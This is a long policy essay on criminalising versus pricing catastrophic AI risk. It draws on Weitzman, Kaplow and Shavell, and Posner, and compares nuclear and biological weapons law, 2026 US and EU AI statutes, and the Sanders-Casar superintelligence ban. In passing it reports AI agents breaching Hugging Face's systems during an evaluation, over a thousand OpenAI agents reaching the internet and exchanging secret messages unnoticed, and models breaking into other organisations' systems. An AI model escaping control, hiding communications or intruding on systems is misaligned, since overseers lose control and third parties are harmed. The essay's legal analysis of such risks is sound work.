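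That happens when harm rises steeply past a threshold. Weitzman mentions the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. AI could have such a threshold too, if only models above some level of ability could design a pandemic virus. A developer that found safety work expensive and went slightly over that level would then do enormous damage, while a limit would keep the developer below it.

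A charge also has a greater advantage when there are many firms with different costs. There are few leading AI developers, and they use similar methods, so this advantage is probably small. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when pollution crosses borders, each country can use the same comparison of slopes to choose between a price and a limit, if the countries' uncertainties are unrelated. But a country that considers only its own losses may set the limit too high for everyone else.

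Uncertainty about the harm makes a charge and a limit worse by the same amount, so it does not appear in the formula. Not knowing how dangerous AI is therefore does not by itself favour a limit. It does favour one when safety costs more in the cases where it does more good, an exception Weitzman covers in a footnote. This seems quite likely for AI, since a more capable model may be both harder to control and more harmful if control fails. Under a fixed charge, a developer would then do less safety work on the models that need it most.

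### Kaplow and Shavell's rising charge

Kaplow and Shavell replied in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* (2002) that Weitzman had compared a limit with an unnecessarily crude charge. In his model, the government had to charge the same rate for every unit, even if some units did much more harm than others. They argued that it could instead publish a schedule of rates that rises with the harm, as income tax rates rise with income. Weitzman had acknowledged that there was no reason in principle to exclude such a schedule, but he considered only simple messages that firms could easily understand.

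In the steeper version of the example, a rising charge leads the factory to remove about 8.7 tonnes if its costs are high and 11.3 if they are low. The table compares each charge with an order to remove 10 tonnes.

| | Harm prevented falls by $500 a tonne | Harm prevented falls by $2,000 a tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge | $4,000 better | $8,000 worse |
| Rising charge | $5,300 better | $2,700 better |

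Kaplow and Shavell point out that a limit is a kind of charge, zero up to the limit and infinite beyond it, which would match the harm only by coincidence. They also argue, contrary to the common view, that a limit is no safer when officials are unsure about the harm. Officials can charge for the expected harm at each level of the activity, and the firm, which knows its own costs, will choose its level accordingly. If costs and harm are connected, the best schedule of charges changes somewhat, but they argue that it still beats a limit.

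The reply is convincing for a polluted river. For an AI catastrophe, it depends on estimates that experts dispute, as any risk charge does. But even a perfect schedule of charges would look much like a limit if harm jumped at a threshold, because a developer might owe a few million dollars below the threshold and more than any developer could afford above it. The two approaches would then differ mainly below the threshold, where a charge would still give developers a reason to reduce smaller risks.

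### The death penalty for careless driving

A limit backed by prison can also stop people from doing things the law permits, which economists call overdeterrence. Posner imagines that the penalty for carelessly injuring someone with a car is death. People would drive too slowly, or give up driving, because anyone can have a moment of carelessness and courts sometimes convict the innocent.

Suppose a researcher would gain $200,000 from a lawful project that resembles a forbidden one, and there is a 1% chance that a court will wrongly convict her. If the punishment is as bad for her as losing $1m, its expected cost is $10,000, and she will go ahead. If it is as bad as losing $50m, the expected cost is $500,000, and she will drop the project. A researcher who dislikes risk would drop it at a lower expected cost.

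Some of the lost projects could be safety research. To find out whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, researchers have to try to get that help from it. A vague law against developing dangerous capabilities might cover their work, and a cautious lawyer would tell them to stop.

Losing some useful research is a small sacrifice if it stops projects that might cause extinction. But the researcher in the example was not running such a project, so society gains no safety when she gives up.

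Posner describes two ways to limit the problem. The law can confine the crime to clear cases, in which the harm far outweighs the burden of avoiding it. Courts will then make fewer mistakes, and heavier penalties will do less damage. Alternatively, it can make guilt easier to prove and the penalty lighter. An AI law could use both approaches, with prison for executives who lie about a dangerous model and fines for companies that exceed a technical limit by accident.

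He also mentions the defence of necessity, which would probably protect a lost, starving hiker who breaks into a cabin for food. A developer might need a similar defence if it skipped a test to release a fix for an ongoing cyberattack.

### Five places to draw the line

Legislators could forbid several kinds of conduct before any catastrophe occurs. The table compares five of them.

| What the law forbids | How clear the line is | What it misses | Harmless work it catches |
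|---|---|---|---|
| Training above a compute limit | Very clear | Dangerous models that need less computing | Large but safe models |
| Building a listed capability | Unclear until someone tests the model | Dangers nobody has listed | Testing and defensive research |
| Releasing a model without a required test | Clear | Use inside the company, and dangers the test does not reveal | Safe models whose developers skipped the test |
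| Ignoring a known danger | Unclear | Developers who avoid finding out | Work whose risks are small or disputed |
| Deceiving a regulator | Clear | Honest developers of dangerous models | Very little, if honest mistakes do not count |

A compute limit caps the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. It resembles the alcohol limit for drivers, since a developer can count its calculations as it goes and stop in time. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such a limit works only if advanced models need large clusters of chips that officials can monitor, and models below the limit are not dangerous. Distributed training, in which developers spread the work over many small clusters, could undermine the first condition.

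The second condition already looks doubtful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier of AI. McCandlish added that using only a 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, a tenth as high.

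Developers can also make a model more capable without crossing the limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further after it is finished), reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power to run it. None of the existing thresholds it examined imposes duties based on the computing used to run a model. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

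A lower threshold would catch more dangerous models, but also more harmless ones. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. No fixed threshold can account for both better training methods, which are a reason to lower it, and growing computing power, which is a reason to raise it.

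OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Because loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, two models could have the same loss and very different abilities.

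Imprisoning someone for crossing a limit that has so little to do with danger would be harsh. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to decide which models officials should examine, then tests and risk assessments to decide what precautions those models need. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends making any threshold written into law easy to change. If crossing the limit only triggers a duty to test, a developer whose safe model is caught by mistake pays for a test.

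A ban on listed capabilities targets the danger more directly. A legislature could, for example, forbid models that can design a pandemic virus, however much computing they use. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so they could commit the crime before they had any way of knowing. A model's abilities also depend on how much computing is used to run it, so a model that could not design the virus in the developer's tests might be able to when a user runs it with more computing.

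Making it a crime to release a model without a required test avoids most of this uncertainty, because the developer knows whether it has run the test. Like the hotel's sprinklers, the test is easy to check, and a developer with a harmless model can avoid any risk of prison by running it. But the law would also have to cover use inside the company. AI agents breached Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

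A crime of ignoring a known danger could cover risks that nobody had thought of when the legislature passed the law. But if an internal test showed that a model deceives its users, the company would have to act on the result or commit a crime, so developers could protect themselves by not testing. The law would therefore need to impose a duty to test as well. Legislators would also have to say how serious a danger must be for the offence to apply, since every powerful model has some known faults.

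Deceiving a regulator is the easiest of the five to condemn, because officials can condemn the lie without knowing whether the model is dangerous. Posner has a category of crimes for conduct that would defeat other laws, such as bribing judges or leaving the scene of an accident. Falsifying test results or hiding a training run belongs in that category.

This largely answers the objection from Cooter's rule. Officials may not know which models are safe, but they can know that developers should test them, report the results honestly and stop when told to. Cooter recommends a sanction in such cases, where officials know the right behaviour but cannot measure the harm.

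Under this answer, a developer could run every test, report honestly that its model might kill millions of people, and release it anyway. To prevent this, the law would have to let a regulator forbid the release and make it a crime to disobey. The regulator would still have to judge the danger and might get it wrong. But the developer would know what the law forbade before it acted, and a mistaken order would delay a useful model without sending anyone to prison.

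### What the developer has to have known

A legislature must also decide which states of mind make someone guilty. Suppose the law requires a test before release, and a company releases a model without one. The table shows whether its chief executive would be guilty under four possible standards.

| What she knew | Strict liability | Negligence | Recklessness | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She checked carefully, but a contractor had forged the results | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
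| She assumed that someone had run the test, and carelessly failed to check | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| She suspected that nobody had run it, and went ahead | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty |
| She knew that nobody had run it | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues for strict liability. He examines AI agents that could organise crimes by hiring people online, who might not know what they were helping to do. He assesses the liability of users, developers, hired workers and the agents themselves in several scenarios, and reaches 20 outcomes. Somebody is clearly guilty in only one. In ten, guilt depends on what the person knew, intended or should have foreseen, and in the other nine the person is not liable.

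To close this gap, Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. He compares an agent that escapes its developer's control to a chemical that leaks into a river. British law can punish a company for such a leak without proof of a guilty mind. Strict liability offences encourage companies to be vigilant. But he has doubts, because users can still get around AI models' safeguards after more than twenty years of research on the problem, and developers are arguably already trying to stop them.

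His doubt is a strong argument against the proposal in its general form. If no amount of care can make a model secure, the threat of punishment can only persuade the developer not to release it. That may be the right result for the most dangerous models, but the law could forbid their release explicitly. An offence that applies once an agent has escaped may also come too late. Strict liability makes more sense when the duty is one a company can nearly always fulfil, such as running a test, and the punishment is a fine. If strict liability carried a prison sentence, the executive who fell for a forgery could go to jail.

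A negligence rule would spare her, but a court would need a standard of reasonable care. Krook explains that under English law, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of opinion in their profession accepts, as long as the practice is logical. AI companies may largely write those standards themselves. Developers might also argue that they could not have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do. Krook answers that several heads of AI companies have publicly said AI may end the world, so they can hardly call the danger unforeseeable.

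The choice between negligence and recklessness matters most for sincere optimists. Suppose a chief executive believes her model has a 1 in 1 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, while most experts put it at 1 in 1,000. She is not reckless, because she is not aware of a serious risk, but a jury might well find her negligent. She may be more dangerous than a cynic who knows the risk and fears prison. But imprisoning people for holding the wrong view on a question that divides experts would frighten many careful developers too. A law that required a regulator's permission would avoid this problem, because even an optimist knows whether she has permission.

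Recklessness is also hard to prove against a company in which thousands of people each know a small part of what it does. Krook recommends an Australian approach that infers a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A company that released agents with no process for testing them could then count as reckless even if no single employee was. That finding would justify fining the company or withdrawing its licence, but a court would still need evidence about an individual before imprisoning them.

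Requiring knowledge gives innocent people the most protection, but it could excuse some very dangerous conduct. The Promise Institute for Human Rights' *The Crime of Ecocide* sets out an international panel of lawyers' proposed definition of a crime of destroying the environment. The offender must know that there is a "substantial likelihood" of severe damage that is widespread or long-term. If an AI law used the same words, a developer who knew of a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction might escape conviction, because few courts would call that a substantial likelihood. The definition covers acts that are either unlawful or wanton, and an act is wanton only if the damage would be clearly excessive compared with the expected benefits, so a developer accused of wantonness could reply that its model might cure cancer.

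### McKinnon's crime of endangering humanity

McKinnon proposes a new international crime that she calls postericide, meaning intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". She says that every existing international crime requires intention, and that none consists of creating a danger. She argues that international criminal law should borrow both recklessness and endangerment from national laws. A state or large company would usually carry out the conduct, but courts would try the individuals responsible, as they already do for other international crimes.

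She defines near extinction as a situation in which some process is under way that would wipe out humanity if it continued. Creating such a process or making one worse would be a crime, even if somebody stopped it in time. She chose near extinction partly because philosophers disagree about why total extinction would be bad. Near extinction plainly harms living people by destroying the security they need for everything else.

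The inclusion of recklessness is important because it means postericide could cover both a terrorist who used an AI model to design a virus that could kill everyone and the company that carelessly let him have the model. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, which would cover the terrorist but not the company.

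McKinnon's comparison with drink-driving also shows the main difficulty. Nobody has figures linking AI models to extinction like those behind the alcohol limit, so a court would have to judge whether a particular release was "fit" to bring extinction about. Developers could not easily predict its decision, and because the penalty would be as grave as the crime, many would avoid lawful work for fear of conviction.

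Narrower national offences would make the crime easier to apply. If a regulator had examined a model, explained why it might cause a catastrophe and forbidden its release, an executive who released it anyway could not claim to have been unaware of the risk.

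## How nuclear, biological and AI laws use prices and prohibitions

American law lets a company run a nuclear power station if it has a licence and insurance, but anyone who works on a nuclear weapon without the government's authority faces at least 25 years in prison. Both could cause a catastrophe, so the reasons the law treats them differently may help legislators decide which AI projects to permit and which to forbid.

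### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors. Wilfully running one without a licence is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and the Commission can fine a licensed operator more than $350,000 a day for each breach of its safety rules. An operator that follows every rule may still have an accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress has extended to 2065, determines who pays when one happens.

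Each large power station must carry $500m of insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166m per reactor, at no more than about $25m a year. With some 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total about $16bn. Above that limit the operators owe nothing, and the Act requires only that Congress consider how to compensate the victims.

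The table shows who would pay for accidents of three sizes. The largest matches the Japanese government's 2016 estimate of the Fukushima disaster's cost, 21.5tn yen (about $190bn).

| Damage | Paid by the station's insurers | Paid by all reactor operators | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5bn | $500m | $4.5bn | Nothing |
| $190bn | $500m | Nearly $16bn | About $174bn |

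These payments are a price in Cooter's sense, since operators owe them for doing something the law permits. After a serious release of radiation, an operator cannot avoid paying by showing that it was careful. But the price is far too low for the largest accidents. If a reactor has a 1 in 1 million chance each year of an accident as costly as Fukushima, the expected harm is $190,000 a year, of which the operators and their insurers can expect to pay about $16,000. Congress accepted this because companies were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could ruin them.

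The United States therefore relies more on licences and inspections than on liability to prevent the worst accidents. The Commission can set demanding standards because engineers can estimate how often the parts of a reactor fail. Its benchmark is that a reactor's core should be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model.

Friedman's proposal to make rival AI developers share the cost of a catastrophe works like the second layer. Nuclear operators do watch one another, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they set up after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and which inspects its members' plants. They seem to have set it up mainly because they feared another accident would shut down the whole industry, which would have cost them much more than their contributions under the Act. AI developers might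 have the same fear after a serious accident, with or without shared liability.

### What makes a bomb different from a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon without authority. The penalty is 25 years to life in prison and a fine of up to $2m. This is a conduct offence, so a person can be convicted even if no weapon ever exists.

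The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one. This test works well because a bomb kills people when it functions as intended, while a reactor kills people only when something goes wrong. Since better engineering makes a bomb more dangerous but a reactor safer for its neighbours, it makes sense to permit reactors and regulate how companies build them.

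Inspectors can also measure a physical difference between reactor fuel and the uranium in bombs. In most reactor fuel, less than 5% of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, compared with about 90% in a typical uranium bomb, and ordinary reactor fuel cannot explode like a bomb. But the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a reactor can go on enriching it for a bomb, so governments license and inspect enrichment plants as well.

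### Germs, weapons and smallpox

Unlike uranium, most germs have no distinct weapons grade. The same anthrax bacteria can be used to test a vaccine or to kill people. American law therefore restricts biological agents mainly by purpose. Anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. A lesser offence, with a maximum of ten years, covers people who knowingly have an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can charge this offence without proving that anyone planned an attack.

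Smallpox is an exception. Since 2004, it has been a crime for anyone in the United States to knowingly make or possess the virus for any purpose without the health secretary's authority. The sentence is again 25 years to life. The ban also covers any derivative that shares more than 85% of the virus's genetic sequence, so scientists can check in advance whether a project is illegal.

Purpose matters less for smallpox because an accident could be as deadly as an attack. In 1978 the virus killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. Her mother caught it and survived, and it spread no further. Far fewer people have immunity today, so another leak could be much worse.

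### Whether AI can be divided the same way

A person who uses an AI model to develop a virus as a weapon already commits the biological weapons offence. A test based on purpose does not cover a developer that loses control of its own model, because the developer did not intend to lose control. Its model, like a reactor, does harm when something goes wrong. Advanced AI is therefore like nuclear power in its purpose, but an accident with it might kill as many people as nuclear weapons could, or more.

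The smallpox law is probably the best precedent for forbidding the most dangerous AI systems, since it applies to well-meaning people too. But it works because scientists can identify the virus, and legislators have no similar test for a dangerous AI system. Computing power is as easy to measure as uranium enrichment, but a developer can make a small model more capable without crossing a compute limit. Nobody can make reactor fuel explode like a nuclear bomb without enriching it further. The skills that make a model useful for designing vaccines may also help it design viruses.

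AI models also differ from uranium because a thief can copy a stolen model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for almost nothing, while enough stolen uranium for one bomb makes only one bomb. If developers need a licence only to release a model, it may therefore come too late, and the law would have to cover how they train and store their models.

A legislature could still copy the structure of nuclear law. It could license the most powerful AI models, require insurance for accidents whose damage someone could pay for, and ban any system that officials can define as clearly as the smallpox virus. No American statute creates such a licensing scheme.

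### What AI law forbids in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially misleading statements about those risks. The state can seek up to $1m for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in July 2026 that it will require annual independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

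None of these laws forbids a developer from releasing a dangerous model, as long as it follows its own plan and reports honestly. In California, a developer that promises less in its plan has less to comply with. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10m for a first violation. Later amendments removed that prohibition and reduced the fines.

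The main duties apply to developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. For a developer just above that level, a $1m fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. For OpenAI, which took in $13bn in 2025, it is about 40 minutes of revenue. The fine is legally a sanction because the law forbids the conduct, but a developer could easily treat it as a small price.

Whether a $1m fine is enough depends on what the developer gains by disobeying. If publishing a safety plan costs $300,000 in staff time, the fine is enough, because it exceeds the savings and everyone can see whether the plan exists. If reporting an incident would delay a release and lose the developer $100m, the same fine is 1% of that loss. Illinois's audits may help, since an auditor can find incidents that a company has hidden, but they do not increase the fine.

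The European Union sets much higher maximums. Its AI Act forbids certain practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. The maximum fine for these practices is €35m or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, 7% would be $910m. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess and reduce the risk of catastrophe, and can face fines of up to €15m or 3% of turnover if they do not. The Act does not prohibit any system, including superintelligence, on the grounds that it might cause a catastrophe.

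A fine of 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue would be $390m. A fine of that size would deter a developer from hiding the incident that threatened its $100m release if the developer expected a chance of punishment above about one in four.

The table classifies the main AI laws, along with older laws that apply to AI. In its last column, "price" means an amount a firm might knowingly pay to go ahead.

| Conduct | Permitted or forbidden | Penalty | Could a firm treat it as a price? |
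|---|---|---|---|
| Training a superintelligent model in the United States | Permitted | None | There is nothing to pay |
| Selling AI software whose defects injure someone (EU, new products from 9 December 2026) | Permitted | Damages for the harm | Yes, it is a price |
| Carelessly releasing a model that injures someone (US negligence law) | Forbidden | Damages, and sometimes punitive damages | Yes, if it gains more than it expects to pay |
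| Failing to publish a safety plan or report a serious incident (California, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois) | Forbidden | Fines, up to $1m for a first violation in California and New York | Yes, easily |
| Neglecting the EU's duties for makers of general-purpose models | Forbidden | Up to €15m or 3% of turnover | Yes, if the gain is large or detection unlikely |
| Using AI for a practice the EU prohibits | Forbidden | Up to €35m or 7% of turnover | Yes, if the gain is large or detection unlikely |
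| Lying to a US federal agency about a model | Forbidden | A fine, and up to 5 years in prison | The firm might, but its executives could not |
| Wilfully breaking US export controls | Forbidden | A fine, and up to 20 years in prison | The firm might, but its executives could not |
| Using a model to develop a biological weapon | Forbidden | Up to life in prison | No |

The first row is the most surprising, because no American statute forbids a company to build a system that could overpower humanity, although the company can be taken to court over a missing safety plan. Tort law would apply only if the system hurt somebody and courts still existed to hear the case. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers defective software as well as physical goods, has the same limit.

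### Two models withdrawn by order

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models. The government neither charged the company a fee nor prosecuted anyone, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had set up only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models and had disclaimed any intention to require licences.

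This kind of order avoids several problems with both prices and punishments. Officials did not have to put a value on the harm, and it did not matter how much Anthropic could pay. If officials were wrong about the danger, their mistake cost the company 19 days of sales from two models, but nobody went to prison. Disobeying the order could still have led to prison, since the maximum sentence for wilfully breaking export controls is 20 years.

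Congress did not write export controls to decide which AI models are safe, so a developer cannot read the statute and work out which model the government will stop next. A government could also use this power to punish a company it disliked. Withdrawal also comes after release, too late to prevent an incident like the breach at Hugging Face. A licensing statute with published standards and a right of appeal would keep most of the advantages of a quick order and give developers fairer warning.

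### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most severe AI bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. It has not become law. The bill would ban most dangerous systems and make violations punishable by prison.

The definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covered any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced covers a system that beats human performance in most domains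 or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Dropping "match" narrows the ban, because a system that is only as good as people no longer meets the first part of the definition.

The bill also bans "superintelligence precursors", systems with any one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and also lists the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even for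 use inside a company.

Stan reports that a pause on other advanced systems would begin at once for those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before a public release. The department would monitor models for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of those capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

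Individuals who broke or tried to evade these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution, in which the company loses its charter and permanently stops doing business.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Sanders and Casar describe the bill's 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme does carry a maximum of 20 years under federal law, but developing an atomic weapon oneself carries a minimum of 25 years. The table compares the bill with that offence and with the ban on smallpox.

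| | Atomic weapons | Smallpox virus | The bill's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | A device whose main purpose is to be a weapon or help develop one | The virus, or a derivative sharing more than 85% of its sequence | A system that beats humans at most tasks, could destroy or disempower humanity, or has a precursor trait |
| State of mind | Knowledge | Knowledge | Recklessness is enough |
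| Prison | 25 years to life | 25 years to life | Up to 20 years |

The bill's sentences are therefore lighter, but according to Reason, its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness might be a reasonable standard if developers could tell which systems were illegal, but the bill's description of them is much the vaguest of the three. Almost every engineer at an AI company presumably now suspects that their model could deceive people, and finishing its training anyway could count as reckless.

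### Whether the bill would outlaw today's AI

Reason's main objection is that the ban on precursors covers models that people already use. It cites a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the word "automate" has no such qualification.

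This objection seems right about the wording. The ban on possession could make the problem worse, because a hobbyist who downloaded a model able to deceive people would possess a system with a forbidden trait. The ban on funding might also reach the people who bought Anthropic's shares in November. The sponsors presumably do not want to imprison these people, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. But the quoted words would leave prosecutors to decide whether to charge them.

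A supporter could answer that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities because some existing models are too dangerous to use. That is a fair reason to regulate those models, but a weaker reason to punish people for possessing them. A better draft would punish developers only for disobeying a department order to change or withdraw a named model.

In an interview in November, Casar also suggested a narrower law, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought that some Republicans might support it. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. It would be hard to define, because AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse results, and there is no obvious point in that process at which the AI starts improving itself.

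### The case for and against a permanent ban

The sponsors base their case on recent accidents and AI companies' promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a way onto the internet and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their models broke into other organisations' systems. All three companies had said they would stop or pause development if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards, but the sponsors say none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

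These accidents are good evidence that developers cannot always control their models and may be slow to notice when they have lost control. The case for a permanent ban is weaker, because better containment and monitoring might have prevented the accidents. The broken promises support the bill more directly. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, whereas a law would make them all stop together, at least within the United States.

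Some people who work at the companies agree. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, "slow it down"'* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. If Scholz is right, no plausible benefit could justify continuing on it.

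The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI a profound mistake, because more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). These benefits are a serious reason not to ban AI in general. But they count against a ban on superintelligence only if they come from systems that beat humans at most tasks and are worth the extra risk of those systems. Castro was responding to the bill's announcement, before its sponsors had introduced the text, and his statement does not compare the benefits with any estimate of the risk. His criticism applies more strongly to the pause and the ban on precursors, because they would cover systems that are useful now.

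The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. He has wanted a federal AI agency since at least 2023. Roll Call reports that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called for a more measured approach.

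Congress could repeal even a permanent law, but the greater difficulty is that the law would bind only one country. If a Chinese company built the system instead, Americans would bear the same risk and have less influence over how the company managed it. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Whether an American ban would make such an agreement more likely depends on diplomacy, which the theory of prices and sanctions does not cover.

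### Fines by the day and a lower threshold

Congress has also considered a prohibition backed by larger fines. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill (text on congress.wiki), would forbid developers to deploy advanced AI outside a federal evaluation programme and fine violators at least $1m a day. A year of fines would total at least $365m, which is 73% of revenue for a developer that earns $500m a year. It would be under 3% for a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, so the largest developers might still regard the minimum fine as a price.

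The programme would test models for signs that they might escape human control or become superintelligent. Officials would have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. Under S. 2938, the government would therefore collect evidence before deciding what to ban permanently, which suits a danger that nobody can yet measure. The Sanders and Casar bill would impose its permanent ban before that evidence was collected.

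Anthropic's own proposal for a federal law, published in October 2026, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*). California's SB 53 uses the same figures. In June 2026 Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to pay for $1bn of damage more than 130 times over. At the official American value of a statistical life, 51 deaths come to about $724m, which Anthropic could also afford.

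The legal threshold for a catastrophe is thus far below the amount of damages a large developer could pay. That threshold is sensible for a duty to test models or report incidents, because these precautions cost little and would be worth taking to prevent much smaller disasters. It would be a poor threshold for deciding which models to forbid, because most of the arguments for replacing payment with prison apply only to harms hundreds or thousands of times larger.

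### Dean Baker's case for existing criminal law

The economist Dean Baker thinks prosecutors could do a good deal without any new statute. In *If the AI executives are driving drunk, we should nail them* (Resilience, 2026), he argues that AI executives knowingly endanger other people for profit, and should expect to pay heavily and perhaps go to jail when something goes wrong. He would welcome sensible regulation but does not trust the Trump administration to provide it, while state prosecutors and private plaintiffs can act without the administration.

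Baker's examples are disasters after which the courts could still function. An AI system might hack into a city's traffic controls and cause fatal crashes, falsify a clinical trial so that a dangerous drug goes on sale, or destroy a bank's records. Existing law could cover many such cases. In most American states, for instance, a person who recklessly causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter.

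A company can be hard to prosecute for a death involving its technology. In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The employee nearest to an accident is often the easiest to convict, while the executives who designed the testing programme can say they relied on the driver to watch the road.

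Baker sets extinction aside, claiming that ordinary AI disasters are millions or even billions of times more likely. That cannot be true if the risk of extinction is anywhere near most estimates. If the chance is 5%, the median in the survey that Friedman cites, an ordinary disaster can be at most 20 times as likely, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. Even if the chance is 1 in 10,000, the limit is 10,000 times.

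Baker's comparison with drunk drivers also supports a stronger law than the one he recommends, because the police can arrest a drunk driver before he hits anyone. Under existing law, a state prosecutor who charged an AI executive before any harm occurred would have to prove a general offence such as reckless endangerment.
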